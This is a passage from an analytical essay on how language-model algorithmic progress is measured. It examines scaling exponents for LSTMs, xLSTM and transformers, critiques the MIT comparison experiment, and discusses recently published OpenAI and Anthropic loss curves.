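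Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and selection can't account for the whole gap between 0.04 and 0.37. In the same simplified model, the bias changes how much of the fall in loss over time is attributed to data and how much to date, but not the total fall. If q is really 0.37, growing datasets explain far more of that fall, and r has to be smaller too. With the fitted values, there is room for algorithmic progress only if datasets grew by less than about 12% a year, and they grew much faster. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues blame the limited range of compute in their data. Leaving out the irreducible loss may also matter. They got similar exponents from a version that includes it, but that version put the irreducible loss near zero, so it hardly tested the effect of a realistic value.

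The criticism still applies to the exponents, whatever the right correction is. If the developers with the best algorithms also ran the largest training runs in recent years, large recent models would have unusually low losses because of both their scale and their better algorithms. The line fitted to them would be steeper even if no algorithm had changed the exponent. If developers with weaker algorithms ran the largest training runs instead, the fit could hide a real change in the exponent.

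### How far the estimates spread

Epoch AI's survey *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by one of the researchers behind the 22,000-fold estimate, calls Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The published estimates it collects for pretraining have error bars that run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some trend lines, fitted to a handful of models, give absurd results such as 30,000-fold a year. The author's best guess, which also covers training after pretraining, is 10-fold a year.

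All the estimates in that collection come from models that developers had already built. Patel and Han (2026) instead ran an experiment, reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a public model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total reduction of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

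| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| The same, with Whitfill's first-pass correction | 1.1-fold | not given |
| Patel and Han, at 10^19 FLOP | 1.9-fold | not given |
| Epoch AI, GPT-3 compared with the newer gpt-oss-20b | not given | 2 to 5 |
| Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

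The rows measure different things, so the small experiment's lower rate isn't clear support for the changing-exponent account, which would attribute it to the experiment's small scale. Patel and Han also suspect that better data helps large models less than small ones, which would make the rate higher at small scale. Their result shows that much of what a date trend records as algorithmic progress may be better data. The historical fit can't separate the two, as its authors admit.

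Epoch AI's survey treats a steeper frontier as one plausible reason why measured progress has been so fast. If efficiency had improved 10-fold a year, it would have risen about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two designs don't look different enough to account for that. But the survey also notes that capabilities kept improving during a year when training compute grew little. This counts against a steeper frontier as the full explanation, because a higher exponent produces larger gains only as compute grows. The author thinks better data explains that year more easily.

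### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026, Pachocki released the losses of 13 OpenAI base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code from the company's own codebase. Outsiders had lacked such a consistent series, and using it avoids many of the inconsistencies between papers. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, at the evaluation organisation METR, got their sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to these losses, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

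An ordinary scaling law with steady growth in compute predicts that the absolute fall in loss gets smaller each year, because reducible loss shrinks by a constant percentage. A higher exponent alone would explain the acceleration only if it were enormous. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, an exponent 1.5 times as high makes reducible loss shrink about 1.5 times as fast in percentage terms, well short of seven times. But adopting a new algorithm can also lower the loss all at once, and with less than a year of models after the break, one or two sudden drops would look much like a steeper trend.

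In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests a less exotic explanation, which is that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining and fixed the problem around March 2026. It would then have applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from that time, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research. gw presents this as the default hypothesis and doesn't claim to have proved it. If it's right, compute and algorithms both jumped within a few months, which makes their effects about as hard to separate as they could be.

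Part of the break may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected switch could hide progress in the earlier years and exaggerate the later acceleration. OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small. Mowshowitz still doubts that the shape is an artifact.

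METR has also tried to explain why broader measures of capability, known as ECI and MCI, show no matching break. Its researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This hypothesis addresses the gap between loss and capability but does not explain why the loss fell.

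Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, covering models from Claude 1 to recent internal ones. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. This omission helps in estimating exponents because it keeps one source of improvement out of the data. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that only the curve's shape is comparable with OpenAI's, because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units. Comparing the shapes also requires care, because a scaling exponent describes reducible loss, and each text has its own irreducible loss to subtract.

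Both companies plot loss against time. If reducible loss falls by 10% from one model to the next, three different changes would produce the same point on the plot. With an exponent of α = 0.154, the developer could have doubled compute. It could also have kept compute the same and used an algorithm with a 10% lower coefficient. Or, if the old and new frontiers cross at 10^14 FLOP, it could have kept a budget of 10^26 FLOP and raised the exponent to about 0.158.

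Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's record and asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That plot would show how much of the fall coincided with larger budgets. It still wouldn't separate coefficients from exponents if every model used a new recipe, because each model would supply only one point on its recipe's frontier. To separate them, a developer would have to publish losses for a newer and an older recipe, each trained at several compute budgets and tested on the same text.

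## Do recurrent networks and transformers scale with different exponents?

Researchers can't separate coefficients from exponents using the historical record alone, but they can try to by training recurrent networks and transformers on the same data at several sizes. Gundlach and colleagues made the most direct comparison of LSTMs and transformers for language. Earlier groups compared recurrent networks with each other or with transformers, on text, speech and translation. In 2025, another group tested a modernised LSTM at much larger scale.

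These results are hard to compare because some groups plotted loss against the amount of data, some against model size and some against compute. The gap between two designs' exponents can be larger on one axis than on another. In the two-variable law, for instance, the compute exponent α depends on both the model-size exponent p and the data exponent q. With p = 0.34 and q = 0.28, lowering p by 10% lowers α by only about 5%.

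### Recurrent networks that share an exponent

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained word-level language models on between 0.1% and 40% of the Billion Word text dataset. They compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, which put each token through several layers of processing before moving on to the next. For each amount of data, they searched for the best model size and plotted the loss of the best models. Loss fell with data at almost exactly the same rate for both architectures, with an exponent of 0.0656. Doubling the LSTM's depth from two layers to four made it about 1.5% worse but didn't change the exponent.

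Hestness and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. Two speech recognisers with very different structures had the same data exponent, 0.299, and replacing the optimizer of a character-level language model lowered its loss by about 5% while barely changing the exponent. They concluded that better architectures shift the curve without making it steeper. They suggested that researchers could therefore test new architectures on small datasets and expect the same relative gains on large ones, which is what the multiplicative model implies.

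The conclusion goes further than the experiments, because none of the models tested was a transformer. Both word-level designs were recurrent, and both speech recognisers relied on LSTM layers, although one added an attention mechanism. Equal data exponents also don't guarantee equal compute exponents. The size of the best two-layer LSTM grew as D^0.69, where D is the amount of data, and that of the best four-layer LSTM as D^0.78. If the number of passes over the data stays the same, compute grows as D^1.69 for two layers and D^1.78 for four, so the shared data exponent becomes a compute exponent of 0.0388 for two layers and 0.0369 for four. The compute advantage of the shallower LSTM would then grow by about 13% with every tenfold increase in compute. This effect is small, and the fitted growth rates are rough, but it wouldn't show up at all in a plot against data.

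### Why LSTMs fall behind later in a text

Kaplan and colleagues added transformers to the comparison in 2020, training them and LSTMs on the same web text in stretches of 1,024 tokens. They plotted loss against the number of parameters, excluding the embeddings that represent tokens and positions. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a stretch as well as transformers did, but worse on later ones. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a parameter exponent of 0.076 for transformers and reported none for LSTMs.

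Parameter count is an imperfect measure of compute. In the same paper, transformers that apply the same parameters repeatedly did slightly better than standard ones of equal size, but slightly worse at equal compute. An ordinary LSTM uses each parameter about once per token, so it needs about as much compute per token as a transformer of the same size with a short context. Even so, the plot doesn't show how much training each design needs to reach the loss shown.

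The LSTM's weakness on later tokens could be a lower exponent or a higher floor. If an LSTM could use only the last 100 tokens, however large it was, its loss on later tokens would level off higher than a transformer's, because a thousand tokens of context make the next token easier to predict than 100 do. About 90% of the tokens in a 1,024-token stretch come after the first 100, so the floor on the average loss would rise by almost as much. But a larger LSTM also has a larger hidden state and may retain more context. If its usable memory grows with its size, its loss keeps falling, perhaps more slowly than a transformer's, and over a limited range that looks like a lower exponent.

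A third possibility is that, at every scale, an LSTM can match a transformer if it has, say, five times as many parameters. The two scaling laws would then differ only in their coefficients, and the multiplicative model would still hold.

Two of Kaplan and colleagues' results on transformers make a widening gap more likely. Loss falls as a power law in a token's position, and it falls faster in larger models, so larger transformers benefit more from added context. During training, transformers also learn short-range patterns before long-range ones. If LSTMs can't use distant tokens, both bigger models and longer training should put them further behind. These results favour a gain that depends on scale, but they don't show whether it follows a power law. They also suggest that the gain depends on the length of the training passages, since a comparison on 50-token passages would hide much of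 the LSTM's weakness.

The LSTM's good results on early tokens may also slightly overstate how well it compares with transformers. Transformers trained on long passages are somewhat less accurate on early tokens because they use part of their capacity to predict later ones. Small transformers trained on only eight tokens at a time could devote all their capacity to early tokens, and they beat the largest 1,024-token transformers on the very first ones.

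### Slopes for speech and gains in translation

Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, put training compute on the horizontal axis. They trained LSTMs and transformers on 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands to predict upcoming frames of the recordings, which had 100 frames a second. The loss was the absolute difference between the predicted and actual sound features. They first found the best width-to-depth ratio for each design, and stopped each run after 300,000 updates, before it had gone through all the data once. In their experiments on model size, the transformers had 2 to 11 layers, or roughly 0.4 million to 66 million parameters by the paper's formulas.

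Droppo and Elibol drew a frontier for each design that none of the runs got below. Both frontiers approached the same loss floor, 0.306, with a slope of −0.167 for LSTMs and −0.197 for transformers. Halving the loss above that floor took 63.5 times as much compute with LSTMs and 33.7 times as much with transformers. LSTMs did better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected transformers to overtake them if the trends continued.

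The ratio of the two exponents is 0.197/0.167, or about 1.18. By the formula from the second section, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain is then proportional to C^0.18, where C is the transformer's compute. Every tenfold increase in C multiplies the gain by about 1.5, so the gain reaches tenfold at about 370,000 times the compute at the crossing point. For the invented pair of algorithms with exponents of 0.06 and 0.09, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 3.2, so the speech result implies a much weaker dependence on scale.

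It is also less precise than the three decimal places suggest. Droppo and Elibol gave no error margins for the slopes. If each were off by 0.01, the gain could grow anywhere from 1.14-fold to 2.1-fold per tenfold increase in compute. Their fits for model size and data have exponents of only 0.016 and 0.019, which would give a compute exponent below 0.01 in the two-variable law. Those fits therefore can't describe reducible loss in the same way as the compute slopes do, so the two compute slopes are best compared only with each other.

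Droppo and Elibol probably undercounted the transformers' compute, and correcting this would make the gap larger. They followed Kaplan and colleagues' conventions for counting compute, which leave out the part of attention's compute that depends on the length of the input. By their own formulas, for a five-second clip, this part adds about 65% to the compute needed to run a two-layer transformer but only 12% for an 11-layer one. If they did leave it out, including it would move the small transformers further to the right on the plot than the large ones and make the transformer's frontier steeper.

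*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, gives a much larger number but no slope. It estimates that transformers were 20 to 50 times more compute-efficient than the best earlier designs at around 10^19 FLOP, based on translation results that Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017. The smaller transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, 23 times less than the 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP for the best earlier system. The larger one took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and performed about as well as an ensemble (a group of networks with combined outputs) that took 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, 52 times as much.

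The gain seems to grow with compute, but we can't fit an exponent to two points that use different comparison systems. The ensemble behind the 52-fold figure was made of ConvS2S networks, which *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017) describes as fully convolutional, so it wasn't recurrent. Ensembles are also a compute-intensive way to improve translation. On English-to-French, one ConvS2S network scored 40.51 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and eight together scored 41.44. The seven extra networks added less than one point, and a single larger network might have added as much with less compute.

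The FLOP figures also include some of the transformer's advantage in parallel processing. Vaswani and colleagues estimated them by multiplying training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed for each chip. A serial LSTM often leaves chips idle, and this method counts operations that the idle chips never performed.

*The Best of Both Worlds* (2018) reported that an updated recurrent translator, RNMT+, scored slightly higher than the larger transformer on English-to-French translation, with a similar number of parameters and fewer operations per forward pass. This shows that at least part of the difference between the 2017 systems came from things other than recurrence. The result can't improve on the 20- to 50-fold estimate, because operations per pass don't measure total training compute.

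*Rethinking LLM Advancement* classifies the transformer as a compute-dependent advance, partly because LSTMs are more efficient at small scale. It cites Droppo and Elibol for the efficiency claim, so the classification isn't independent evidence of a steeper slope for transformers.

### A modern recurrent design that beats transformers

xLSTM is an updated LSTM that can process all positions in parallel during training. Like a transformer, it alternates between layers that combine information across positions and feedforward layers that process each position separately. Where a transformer uses attention, it uses a recurrent memory, so its cost grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

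In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared xLSTM with transformers built like Meta's Llama 2. They trained 672 models on filtered web text, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP each. They counted each design's operations in detail because the usual 6ND rule leaves out the operations that differ between them. xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget.

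xLSTM's lead over transformers comes from the coefficient, not the exponent. Beck and colleagues fitted a separate power law for each ratio of training tokens to parameters. At 22 tokens per parameter, close to the compute-optimal ratio, the exponent was 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for transformers. At ratios from 44 to 550, it was 0.046 or 0.047 for xLSTM and between 0.047 and 0.049 for transformers. If the exponents at 22 tokens per parameter are taken literally, xLSTM's compute advantage shrinks by about 13% with every tenfold increase in compute.

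Even this small difference may not be real, because the fits don't subtract a floor. If two designs had the same true exponent and a floor of 1.7, but losses of 2.50 and 2.45, a fit without a floor would give the better design an exponent about 4% lower, because a smaller share of its loss is reducible. The fitted exponents for xLSTM are 2% to 6% lower than those for transformers. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, also expect current language models to have nearly equal exponents and different coefficients.

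The treatment of the floor varies across the studies that fitted exponents:

| Study | Designs | Horizontal axis | Floor subtracted? | Exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, words | LSTM and recurrent highway network | Data | No | 0.066 for both |
| Kaplan and colleagues, web text | LSTM and transformer | Parameters | No | 0.076 for transformers, none given for LSTMs |
| Droppo and Elibol, speech | LSTM and transformer | Compute | Yes | 0.167 and 0.197 |
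| Beck and colleagues, web text | xLSTM and transformer | Compute | No | 0.046–0.047 and 0.047–0.050 |

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), one set of transformer runs gives an exponent of 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with one, a difference of about 1.5 times, which is as large as the difference between the two invented algorithms. A curve whose exponent falls from about 0.115 at small scale to 0.032 at large scale also fits the same runs. Exponents from different studies therefore can't be compared unless the studies used the same kind of fit over a similar range.

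Beck and colleagues attribute xLSTM's lead to its using less compute to combine information across positions. At the best model size for each compute budget, the two designs have nearly the same loss for a given number of parameters, but xLSTM can have more parameters for the same compute. The advantage grows with the length of the training sequences, which was 8,192 tokens in most runs. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention across that many tokens more than doubles the compute needed to run a transformer with a width of 512, but adds only about 17% at a width of 4,096. If sequence length stays fixed, attention therefore adds proportionally less compute as transformers get larger, which could account for some of their slightly higher exponent.

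The comparison may favour xLSTM somewhat. Some of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that develops it, and they trained both designs with a recipe adapted from an earlier xLSTM model. They measured only loss, not performance on other tasks. Still, a weakness like the one Kaplan and colleagues found in LSTMs should have been obvious with a context of 8,192 tokens.

Since xLSTM changes how an LSTM's memory works, its success might not carry over to more traditional recurrence. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested designs closer to the original LSTM. They trained nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel by treating all the steps as one system of equations and solving it with a few rounds of successive approximation. To do this, they simplified the LSTM and a related network, the GRU, so that each number in the memory depends only on its own past value,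 and left the mixing of those numbers to other layers. They then replaced a transformer's attention with these networks and added some components from Mamba2, another modern recurrent design.

Danieli and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 400 million to 7 billion parameters, and increased the training data in proportion to model size. At 7 billion, the LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16 and the GRU 9.19, where lower is better. Both beat the transformer's 9.55, while Mamba2 did best with 8.62. The researchers didn't fit exponents, and we can't tell from a lead at one size how quickly each architecture improves with scale. The transformer could also have trailed because it was poorly tuned. Still, the result gives no sign that these simplified LSTMs and GRUs fall behind at large scale.

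Recurrence alone doesn't give a network a clearly lower exponent. If older LSTMs do scale worse, the cause may be how much their memory can hold, how they update it, or the lack of feedforward layers and other components that modern recurrent networks share with transformers. None of the modern results shows that an LSTM from before 2017 would have scaled as well as a transformer. Estimates of past algorithmic progress depend on the older LSTM's exponent because language-model developers switched from that design to transformers.

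## What did the MIT experiment measure, and how sound is it?

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found that the older LSTM's loss falls more slowly than the transformer's as compute grows. They published their comparison in November 2025 and revised it a year later. Their evidence that the transformer was ahead at small scale is strong, but their estimate of how fast its lead grows is much less certain, because the fits cover a short range and a better LSTM might have scaled differently.

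### Three designs trained on the same text

All the models trained on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, in passages of 128 tokens. They used the GPT-2 tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

The "modern" transformer is a small, ordinary language model with today's standard components. The "retro" transformer reverts four of them to approximate an early transformer:

| Component | Modern transformer | Retro transformer |
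|---|---|---|
| Activation function in the feedforward layers | SwiGLU | GeLU |
| Normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | RMSNorm, before each block | Layer normalization, after each block |
| How the network represents a token's position | Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding |
| How the learning rate falls after its initial warmup | Cosine curve | Inverse square root |

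The third design is a plain single-layer LSTM. Most of its settings come from Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, who showed in 2017 how much careful tuning could improve LSTM language models. Gundlach and colleagues left out later variants such as xLSTM because they wanted a baseline from before the transformer.

The experiment varied the width of each network, meaning how many numbers represent each token, from 32 to 256 for the transformers and from 32 to 384 for the LSTMs. This gave transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million. The transformers also gained layers as they got wider, while the LSTMs always had one.

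Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual compute-optimal ratio. Stopping a run too early can distort the frontier, while continuing too long only moves the run away from it.

The researchers put the most effort into tuning the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. For each design, they tried values from 0.001 to 0.1 on at least four model sizes, then searched more finely around the best values. They fitted a power law to the results and used it to set the learning rate at every size. To save compute, these trial runs used 5% of the normal number of training tokens.

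### A lead that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues set the irreducible loss at 1.9, subtracted it, and fitted a power law to each design's frontier from 10^16 FLOP upward. The last two columns below follow from their fits:

| Design | Coefficient | Exponent | Reducible loss at 10^16 FLOP | Reducible loss at 10^17 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 2.80 | 2.26 |
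| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 2.82 | 2.30 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 3.36 | 2.88 |

The LSTM has the smallest coefficient even though its losses are the highest. The coefficient is the reducible loss the formula would give at one FLOP, far below the compute of any real training run, so it can't be used on its own to rank the designs.

The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The ratio of the two exponents is about 1.39, so every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its compute-equivalent gain by about 2.4. In Droppo and Elibol's speech experiment, the same increase multiplied the gain by only about 1.5.

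The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, 0.093 and 0.089. If real, the difference would make the modern version's advantage grow by about 11% with every tenfold increase in compute, which is too little to take seriously with models this small. Gundlach and colleagues also trained the modern transformer with SGD, a simpler optimizer than their usual AdamW. SGD was less efficient and less stable, but loss fell with compute at about the same rate.

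These two comparisons work as controls. The same procedure that finds a large difference in exponents between LSTMs and transformers finds almost none between two transformers or two optimizers, so it doesn't automatically produce different exponents. But both controls use transformers, so neither would reveal a problem with how the researchers set up the LSTM.

### Does the transformer's exponent look right?

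Gundlach and colleagues are more confident in their results because their transformer exponent, 0.093, is close to the one found in a larger experiment. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues trained transformers with 5 million to 901 million parameters and found an exponent of about 0.1. Gundlach and colleagues give the range of that paper's fits as 0.092 to 0.106, which just includes their own value. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law implies a much higher exponent, 0.154.

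The MIT paper attributes the difference from Hoffmann and colleagues to different data and a different tokenizer, and describes its tokenizer as the one Porian and colleagues used. Porian and colleagues actually used a different tokenizer, from the model GPT-NeoX, with a vocabulary of almost the same size. They also trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, 16 times as long as the MIT passages. The close agreement may therefore be partly luck.

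A larger vocabulary makes each prediction harder but reduces the number of predictions. These effects don't cancel out, so *The Languini Kitchen* (Stanić, Ashley and colleagues, 2023) divides the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens.

Changing the units alone wouldn't change the exponent. If every token became 20% longer and 20% harder to predict, the reducible and irreducible loss would both rise by 20%, and the slope on logarithmic axes would stay the same. But real tokenizers change some predictions more than others, and subtracting an irreducible loss estimated with a different tokenizer will bend the curve. Texts also differ in their mix of easy and difficult patterns, so loss can fall at different rates even with the same tokenizer. Finally, Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent comes from a two-variable formula fitted to far larger models, rather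 than from a line through a small-scale frontier.

Mixing exponents from different experiments can produce absurd results. With 0.154 for transformers from Hoffmann and colleagues and 0.067 for LSTMs from the MIT experiment, the transformer's gain would grow about 20-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. Only the ratio between exponents measured under the same conditions is useful here. The agreement with Porian and colleagues supports the MIT experiment's transformer exponent, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on LSTM scaling that could support its LSTM exponent.

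### The two fits hardly overlap

The 7.9-fold and 29-fold gaps both depend on extending the fitted lines. By the 6ND rule, the largest LSTM run took about 10^17 FLOP. The fit starts at 10^16 FLOP, so the LSTM's exponent was fitted over only a tenfold range of compute. The 29-fold gap is partly an extrapolation, because the LSTM's fitted line reaches a reducible loss of 2.5 only at about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, eight times the compute of the largest run.

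The 7.9-fold gap has the opposite problem, because both points lie below the range of the fits. The transformer reaches a reducible loss of 3.4 at about 10^15 FLOP and the LSTM at a little under 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues did train models in that region, and when they compare individual training curves instead of fitted lines, the gap is 5.9-fold. The individual curves show a 2.7-fold difference between the modern and retro transformers, while the fitted lines show little difference at that loss. Either the lines don't describe the smallest runs well or the individual runs weren't on the frontier.

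The two fits also cover ranges of loss that don't overlap. Between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP, the LSTM's reducible loss falls from 3.36 to 2.88, while the transformer's is already 2.80 where its fit begins. Comparing the compute each design needs to reach the same loss therefore requires extending at least one line beyond the data used to fit it. Over the LSTM's fitted range of losses, the lines imply that the compute gap grows from about 7-fold to about 14-fold. The safest way to check this growth would be to read the gap from the raw frontiers at two losses that both designs reached.

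Forethought considers the LSTM comparison good evidence that scale-dependent algorithms are important, relying on the first version's gaps of about 6-fold and 28-fold. Forethought seems right about the direction of the effect, but the exact exponent is less certain because the fitted range is so short.

The choice of 1.9 for the irreducible loss has little effect on the ratio of the two exponents. Published estimates for similar text range from about 1.7 to 2.0. With the same fitted losses, subtracting 1.7 from both designs lowers the exponents to about 0.086 and 0.063, while subtracting 2.1 raises them to about 0.101 and 0.072. The ratio stays between 1.37 and 1.42 because both exponents move together.

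A different floor for each design would matter much more. If the LSTM levelled off at about 2.8 instead of 1.9, its losses between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP would fit the same exponent as the transformer's. Gundlach and colleagues partly checked this by letting the floor vary between 1.3 and 2.2, and got values near 1.9 for all three designs. This is only limited evidence against a much higher floor for the LSTM. The fit could have gone to the upper limit and didn't, but the LSTM's total loss never gets much below 4.8, and it is hard to estimate from losses that high where the curve will flatten.

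### Tuning errors are larger than the statistical ones

The statistical intervals around the exponents are narrow, but they only show how well a line fits the recorded losses. A design might have reached lower losses with better settings, and the intervals don't account for that. Many of the points also come from the same few training runs, so they aren't independent measurements.

A fairly small improvement in the LSTM's loss could remove the difference between the exponents. If its loss at 10^16 FLOP is right, but better settings would lower its loss at 10^17 FLOP by 0.17, its exponent would be about 0.093, the same as the modern transformer's. An error that raised reducible loss by the same percentage at every size would change only the coefficient.

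Porian and colleagues found that tuning errors can be much larger than 0.17 and vary with scale. In their small models, shortening the warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises, lowered the loss by up to 0.5. Choosing the optimizer's settings separately for each model size lowered it by up to another 0.5. Neither change helped much in their larger models. If the small LSTMs had the same problem, correcting it would flatten the LSTM's frontier and widen the difference between the exponents. The MIT team avoided the worst of this problem by making the warmup 10% of every run.

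The batch size could also have hurt the larger models more than the smaller ones. Gundlach and colleagues updated every model after each batch of 64 passages of 128 tokens, or 8,192 tokens in total. Porian and colleagues found that the best batch was about 41,000 tokens for a model with 5 million parameters and 131,000 for one with 28 million, and that smaller batches gave worse results. The best sizes may differ for shorter passages or for LSTMs. But if they also grow with model size in those cases, a fixed batch puts larger models at a growing disadvantage, and it might affect one architecture more than the other.

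The short learning-rate trials are another possible source of error, since the best rate for 5% of a run may be too high for the full run. Reading the frontier from runs in progress creates a related problem. Halfway through a run with a cosine schedule, the learning rate is still more than half its peak, so the loss is higher than in a run planned to end there. Porian and colleagues found that matching the schedule to each compute budget lowers the loss more at larger budgets. The mismatch probably affects both exponents in the MIT experiment, and we can't tell what it does to their ratio.

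One useful test of a scaling law is to predict the loss of a larger run before doing it. Porian and colleagues did this with a transformer trained with about 8 × 10^19 FLOP. The fit to their properly tuned runs predicted the loss closely, while the fits to their other runs extrapolated poorly. They suggest that a predictable trend is a sign of good settings. The LSTM runs stop at 10^17 FLOP, so nobody can yet judge their settings this way.

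### Was the LSTM good enough?

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that "golden" settings for the LSTM could shrink the gap or even change the scaling relationship, and that large searches at every size might find an LSTM that scales better. They cite SGD as a warning, because researchers long considered it inherently inferior for training transformers until others found settings that nearly closed the gap. They also note that researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well. The LSTM got as many learning-rate trials as the transformers in this experiment, but it hadn't had those years of work on large web datasets.

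Gundlach and colleagues did test two of their most important choices, including whether to use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it from memorizing a small dataset. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom had used dropout and recommended a setting for it. At a width of 64, with learning rates tuned separately, the MIT team's LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with that setting and 5.9 without dropout, so turning it off made the baseline much stronger. Settings from older, smaller datasets can evidently transfer badly to this one, which is a reason to question the older settings that the team kept.

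The other test used a two-layer LSTM. It did worse than the one-layer version at both the smallest and largest sizes and had a lower exponent, so using a single layer doesn't seem to have handicapped the LSTM. This agrees with Hestness and colleagues, whose four-layer LSTM did slightly worse than their two-layer one. But an extra layer adds few parameters to these models, only about 6% at a width of 384. A deeper network that is so little larger and still does worse may be hard to train with these settings, rather than badly designed.

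The extra layer adds relatively little to the model's size because the largest LSTM is almost entirely a token table, which stores 384 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens. The model uses this table both to read tokens and to score possible next tokens. The table accounts for 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, leaving only 1.2 million for the recurrent network that processes the context. In the largest transformer, about 16 million of the 29 million parameters are outside the table.

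Gundlach and colleagues don't list this problem among their limitations, and it could affect the exponents directly. The table accounts for nearly all the parameters in the smallest models of both designs. As the transformer grows, more than half of its parameters end up in the layers that process context, compared with about 6% in the LSTM. The transformer might improve faster partly because of where its extra parameters go.

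An LSTM doesn't have to divide its parameters this way. With 128 numbers per token instead of 384, the table would shrink to 6.4 million parameters. The recurrent network could then be about 1,800 units wide with the same total number of parameters, if a small extra layer converted its output back to 128 numbers. This model might perform worse, because narrower token vectors hold less information. But until someone tries it, we can't tell from the experiment whether the low exponent comes from recurrence or from putting nearly all of the model's parameters in the table.

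The LSTM also learned from shorter stretches of text than the transformer did. The MIT team trained it with truncated backpropagation, a common way to save computer memory. In the usual version of this method, an LSTM reads a long passage in windows, here of 32 tokens, and carries its internal state from one window to the next. But when it makes a bad prediction, training adjusts only how it handles the tokens in the current window. On average, training can therefore draw on only about 16 earlier tokens per prediction, compared with about 64 for the transformer, which trained on 128-token passages.

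This could lower the LSTM's exponent if larger models would gain more from distant text, as Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest. Using passages of only 128 tokens has the opposite effect, since it hides much of the LSTM's weakness on later tokens. We don't know which effect is stronger.

How much these objections matter depends on what we want to learn from the experiment. If we want to estimate past progress, the old algorithm includes the training habits of its time, so a 32-token window is reasonable in the baseline if developers really trained that way. The LSTM baseline should still use better settings that anyone could have found in 2016. If we want to know whether attention itself changes the exponent, the window and the oversized token table are both confounders.

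*The Languini Kitchen* shows how much the choice of LSTM can matter. Stanić and colleagues redesigned the LSTM to process text about ten times faster and compared it with a transformer based on GPT-2. They trained both on a large collection of books, for the equivalent of 6 to 96 hours on one graphics card. The transformer did better at every training length, but the LSTM's loss fell faster as training time increased. If both trends continued, the LSTM would catch up at about 50,000 hours.

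That is the reverse of the MIT result, but the experiments don't directly contradict each other because Stanić and colleagues changed the LSTM's design and measured hours instead of FLOP. A constant tenfold speed advantage would shift the LSTM's curve without changing its slope, so speed alone can't explain the higher exponent unless the advantage grows with model size. They also found that their LSTM needed fewer additional training tokens for the same improvement. But the predicted crossing point is more than 500 times their largest budget, an even longer extrapolation than the one behind the MIT team's 29-fold gap.

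## How does the exponent gap change estimates of past algorithmic progress?

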